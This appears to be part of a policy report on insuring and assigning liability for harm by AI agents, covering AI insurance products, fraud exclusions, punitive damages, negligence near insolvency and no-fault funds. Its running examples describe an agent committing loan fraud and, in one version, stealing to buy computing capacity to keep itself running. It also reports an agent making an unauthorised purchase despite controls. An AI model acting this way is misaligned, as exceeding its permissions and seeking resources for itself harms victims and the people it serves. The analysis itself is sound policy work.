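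Other insurers have begun to sell cover specifically for AI. Armilla AI (2026), which sells policies backed by the Lloyd's of London market, offers up to $25 million per organisation. Its policies cover third parties' financial losses from model errors, as well as claims over an agent's incorrect decisions or improper use of tools. Testudo, also backed by Lloyd's, offers US companies up to $8.5 million, according to Insurance Insider's *Testudo launches AI-focused GL cover backed by Lloyd’s*.

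Testudo's policy might suit the shop owner, but not the other parties. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* explains that Testudo would not yet insure developers, or firms that customise a model for a particular application. Testudo expected ordinary technology policies to cover developers and vendors. If a small fine-tuner's technology policy excluded AI, neither policy would cover it. Testudo's policies are also "claims-made", so they generally cover only claims made while the policy is running. If the shop closed and stopped paying premiums before the lender discovered the fraud, the lender might get nothing.

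Armilla's announcement lists coverage limits but no prices. AIUC, a start-up, combines insurance with a safety standard and independent audits that try to make agents fail. Fortune (2025) reports that AIUC's prices reflect how safe the agent is, much as the insurer in the example charges less for a shop with loan approvals. But the actuary James Li writes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that pricing remains unsettled because agents leave sparse records and don't always behave the same way twice.

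The largest developers can pay for many frauds themselves but can't buy nearly enough insurance for a catastrophe. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Anthropic told investors that losses from a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Its insurance had not fully covered a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic has also promised to reimburse some other parties' losses without limit, so it could have to pay for claims made against them.

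### Whether a policy would cover the agent's fraud

Liability policies commonly exclude harm the policyholder intended, and professional policies commonly exclude dishonest or criminal acts. Whether these exclusions apply to fraud or theft by an AI agent depends largely on whose acts they refer to.

In *Liberty Surplus v. Ledesma & Meyer* (2018), a building firm's employee had sexually abused a girl at a school where the firm was working. The insurer argued that deliberate abuse could not be an accident under the firm's policy. The California Supreme Court held that the abuse could be an accident from the firm's point of view if it resulted from the firm's alleged carelessness in hiring and supervising the man.

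Neither the shop owner nor the deployer intended the fraud. The agent is not a policyholder, so an exclusion for harm that "the insured" intended should not apply. Rhode Island's proposed presumption about mental states should not change this, because it concerns the AI system's intent, not its developer's.

Some exclusions instead cover any fraudulent or criminal act, whoever commits it. Under such an exclusion, stronger proof that the agent had committed deceit would also give the insurer a stronger reason not to pay. The lender could try to base its claim on a careless failure to require loan approvals, but negligence law seldom covers purely financial loss, so the policy might exclude the only kind of claim the lender could win.

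The new policies leave it partly unclear whether they cover fraud or theft by an agent. Testudo's covers financial loss from "negligent acts, errors, omissions, misstatements, or misrepresentations", according to Independent Agent. A false loan application is a misrepresentation, but an insurer could argue that "negligent" applies to the whole list. Armilla's announcement doesn't mention fraud. The start-up Klaimee comes closest to the shop case, advertising cover for an agent that takes an unauthorised action with financial consequences, but the policy itself may contain exclusions.

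The agent's purpose could also affect insurance cover. Professional policies often cover only wrongs committed in providing the policyholder's services. If an agent running a shop borrowed money to buy stock, the deployer's insurer might accept that this was part of running the shop, but deny it if the agent borrowed to buy computing capacity for itself. A policy that clearly covered unauthorised actions would avoid this dispute.

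### Punitive damages for uninsurable catastrophes

Compensation alone gives a developer little reason to consider any damage from a catastrophe beyond what it could pay. Weil and colleagues propose expanding punitive damages, which are paid on top of compensation. Courts would award them in smaller cases, including near misses, where the same kind of failure might have caused a catastrophe.

Suppose a developer with $10 billion plans to release a model that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe because of a flaw. The expected harm is $10 million, but the developer can lose only its $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $100,000. The same flaw will also cause about 100 frauds of $90,000 each. If a court adds $99,000 of punitive damages to each fraud, the developer expects to pay another $9.9 million, which is the difference between the expected harm and its own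 expected loss from the catastrophe.

Suppose a $6 million precaution would halve both risks. If the developer has to pay only compensation, the precaution reduces its expected liability by $4.55 million, which is less than the precaution costs, so the developer doesn't take it. With punitive damages, the reduction is $9.5 million, so the developer takes the precaution. The proposal works because courts collect the money while the developer can still pay.

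It also assumes that preventing the small frauds makes the catastrophe less likely. But a developer might prevent the frauds, and so avoid the punitive damages, by blocking all loan applications without fixing the underlying flaw. The case for a large award is stronger in the compute version, because an agent that steals to keep itself running seems a better warning of a later catastrophe than one that steals to buy stock.

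Someone would also have to estimate the chance of catastrophe. If it were one in a million, the right award in the example would be only $9,900 per fraud. Courts have little evidence for choosing between these figures, although a rough award may be better than ignoring the risk.

The law now allows punitive damages mainly for malicious or recklessly indifferent conduct, so a developer that had taken reasonable care would not owe them. The Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of more than nine times the compensation will be constitutional. If the flaw in the example caused only one fraud, the necessary award would be 110 times the lender's loss.

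Weil and colleagues think insurers may have to cover liability for near misses, which would give them a reason to look for catastrophic flaws. But ISO has introduced an optional exclusion for punitive damages, with a proposed start date of January 2026, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2025). A large developer without cover would have to pay the award from its own funds, which is good for deterrence, but a small fine-tuner would probably go bankrupt.

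### Incentives near insolvency

Shavell argued that negligence works better than strict liability on people who can't pay for all the harm they cause, and Ramakrishnan applies this to AI developers. In one example, a developer with $5 billion could cause $200 billion of harm. It can choose among three safety programmes, which the table compares with doing nothing. The negligence column applies if courts require the advanced programme and can tell whether the developer used it.

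| Programme | Cost | Risk of disaster | Society's expected cost | Developer's under strict liability | Developer's under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4,000 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million | $50 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million | $200 million |

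Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic programme because it would lose the same $5 billion in any disaster. Under negligence, it chooses the advanced programme, which frees it from liability and so costs the least. Ramakrishnan adds that a company's lawyers can then tell its managers that better testing may save the company, an argument they can't make under strict liability. The malfunction doctrine would preserve some of this incentive, because a developer could still persuade a jury that it had taken care.

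These numbers don't support Ramakrishnan's view that negligence would also give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme. If courts required that programme, the developer would do better to use the basic one, at an expected cost of $60 million, and risk bankruptcy. Society would then be worse off than if the courts had required less. Requiring the developer to insure against the full $200 billion could solve the problem, but no insurer is likely to sell such a policy. This supports Ramakrishnan's broader conclusion that governments need to regulate the most capable models before anything goes wrong.

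### Liability, immunity or a fund

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares three approaches to harm from AI agents. The "stick" is ordinary liability, the "carrot" is immunity in return for safeguards, and the "net" is a fund that pays victims regardless of fault.

Haykel warns that a victim's own carelessness may defeat the claim. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and Washington, DC, a claimant who is even 1% at fault recovers nothing in a negligence claim, so a lender that had not properly checked an applicant's identity could lose its whole claim. Haykel suggests presuming developers liable when an agent departs from published safety methods or industry practice. That would make liability easier to prove, but it would not help victims collect from a bankrupt developer.

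Immunity would encourage developers to accept audits or publish more about their systems. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would give certified developers a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage. It could defeat a neighbour's claim over a fire but would not affect a lender's claim for financial loss. The federal RISE Act, also proposed in 2025, would protect developers when licensed professionals such as doctors or financial advisers use their systems. The professional would be responsible instead, so the victim's compensation could depend on the professional's savings and insurance.

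Haykel doubts that safeguards are reliable enough to justify full immunity. OpenAI's Operator once spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, despite controls meant to prevent such purchases. Private auditors may also be lenient to win customers. Haykel suggests limiting the immunity to claims by a developer's own customers, which would preserve the lender's right to sue. Another option is to cap damages, which would make the risk easier to insure but leave victims to bear any losses above the cap.

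A no-fault fund would help the lender most directly. The industry-funded US vaccine injury programme has paid out more than $4 billion since the 1980s. Administrators of a similar fund for AI agents would only have to check that a covered harm had occurred, so the agent's reason for taking the money wouldn't matter.

A voluntary fund could lose its safest members. Suppose one developer's agents cause an average loss of $900 per shop, another's cause $4,500, and both developers serve the same number of shops. A fund that charges each developer the average of $2,700 per shop overcharges the safer one. If the safer developer leaves, the fund has to charge the other $4,500 per shop. Compulsory membership would keep both in the fund, but the safer developer would subsidise the riskier one unless contributions depended on each firm's record.

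Haykel proposes starting with narrow trials, such as a fund for unauthorised transactions by AI financial agents, and collecting incident reports to help set contributions. The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund is a useful model because it compensates victims when whoever caused the spill can't or won't pay, then tries to recover the money from them. An AI fund could pay the lender promptly, then seek the money from the deployer. In the compute version, the fund might recover nothing under present law, and its contributors would bear the loss. It could pay the stranger's $5,000 in full but only part of the lender's $90,000, so the lender would still have a reason to check who was borrowing.
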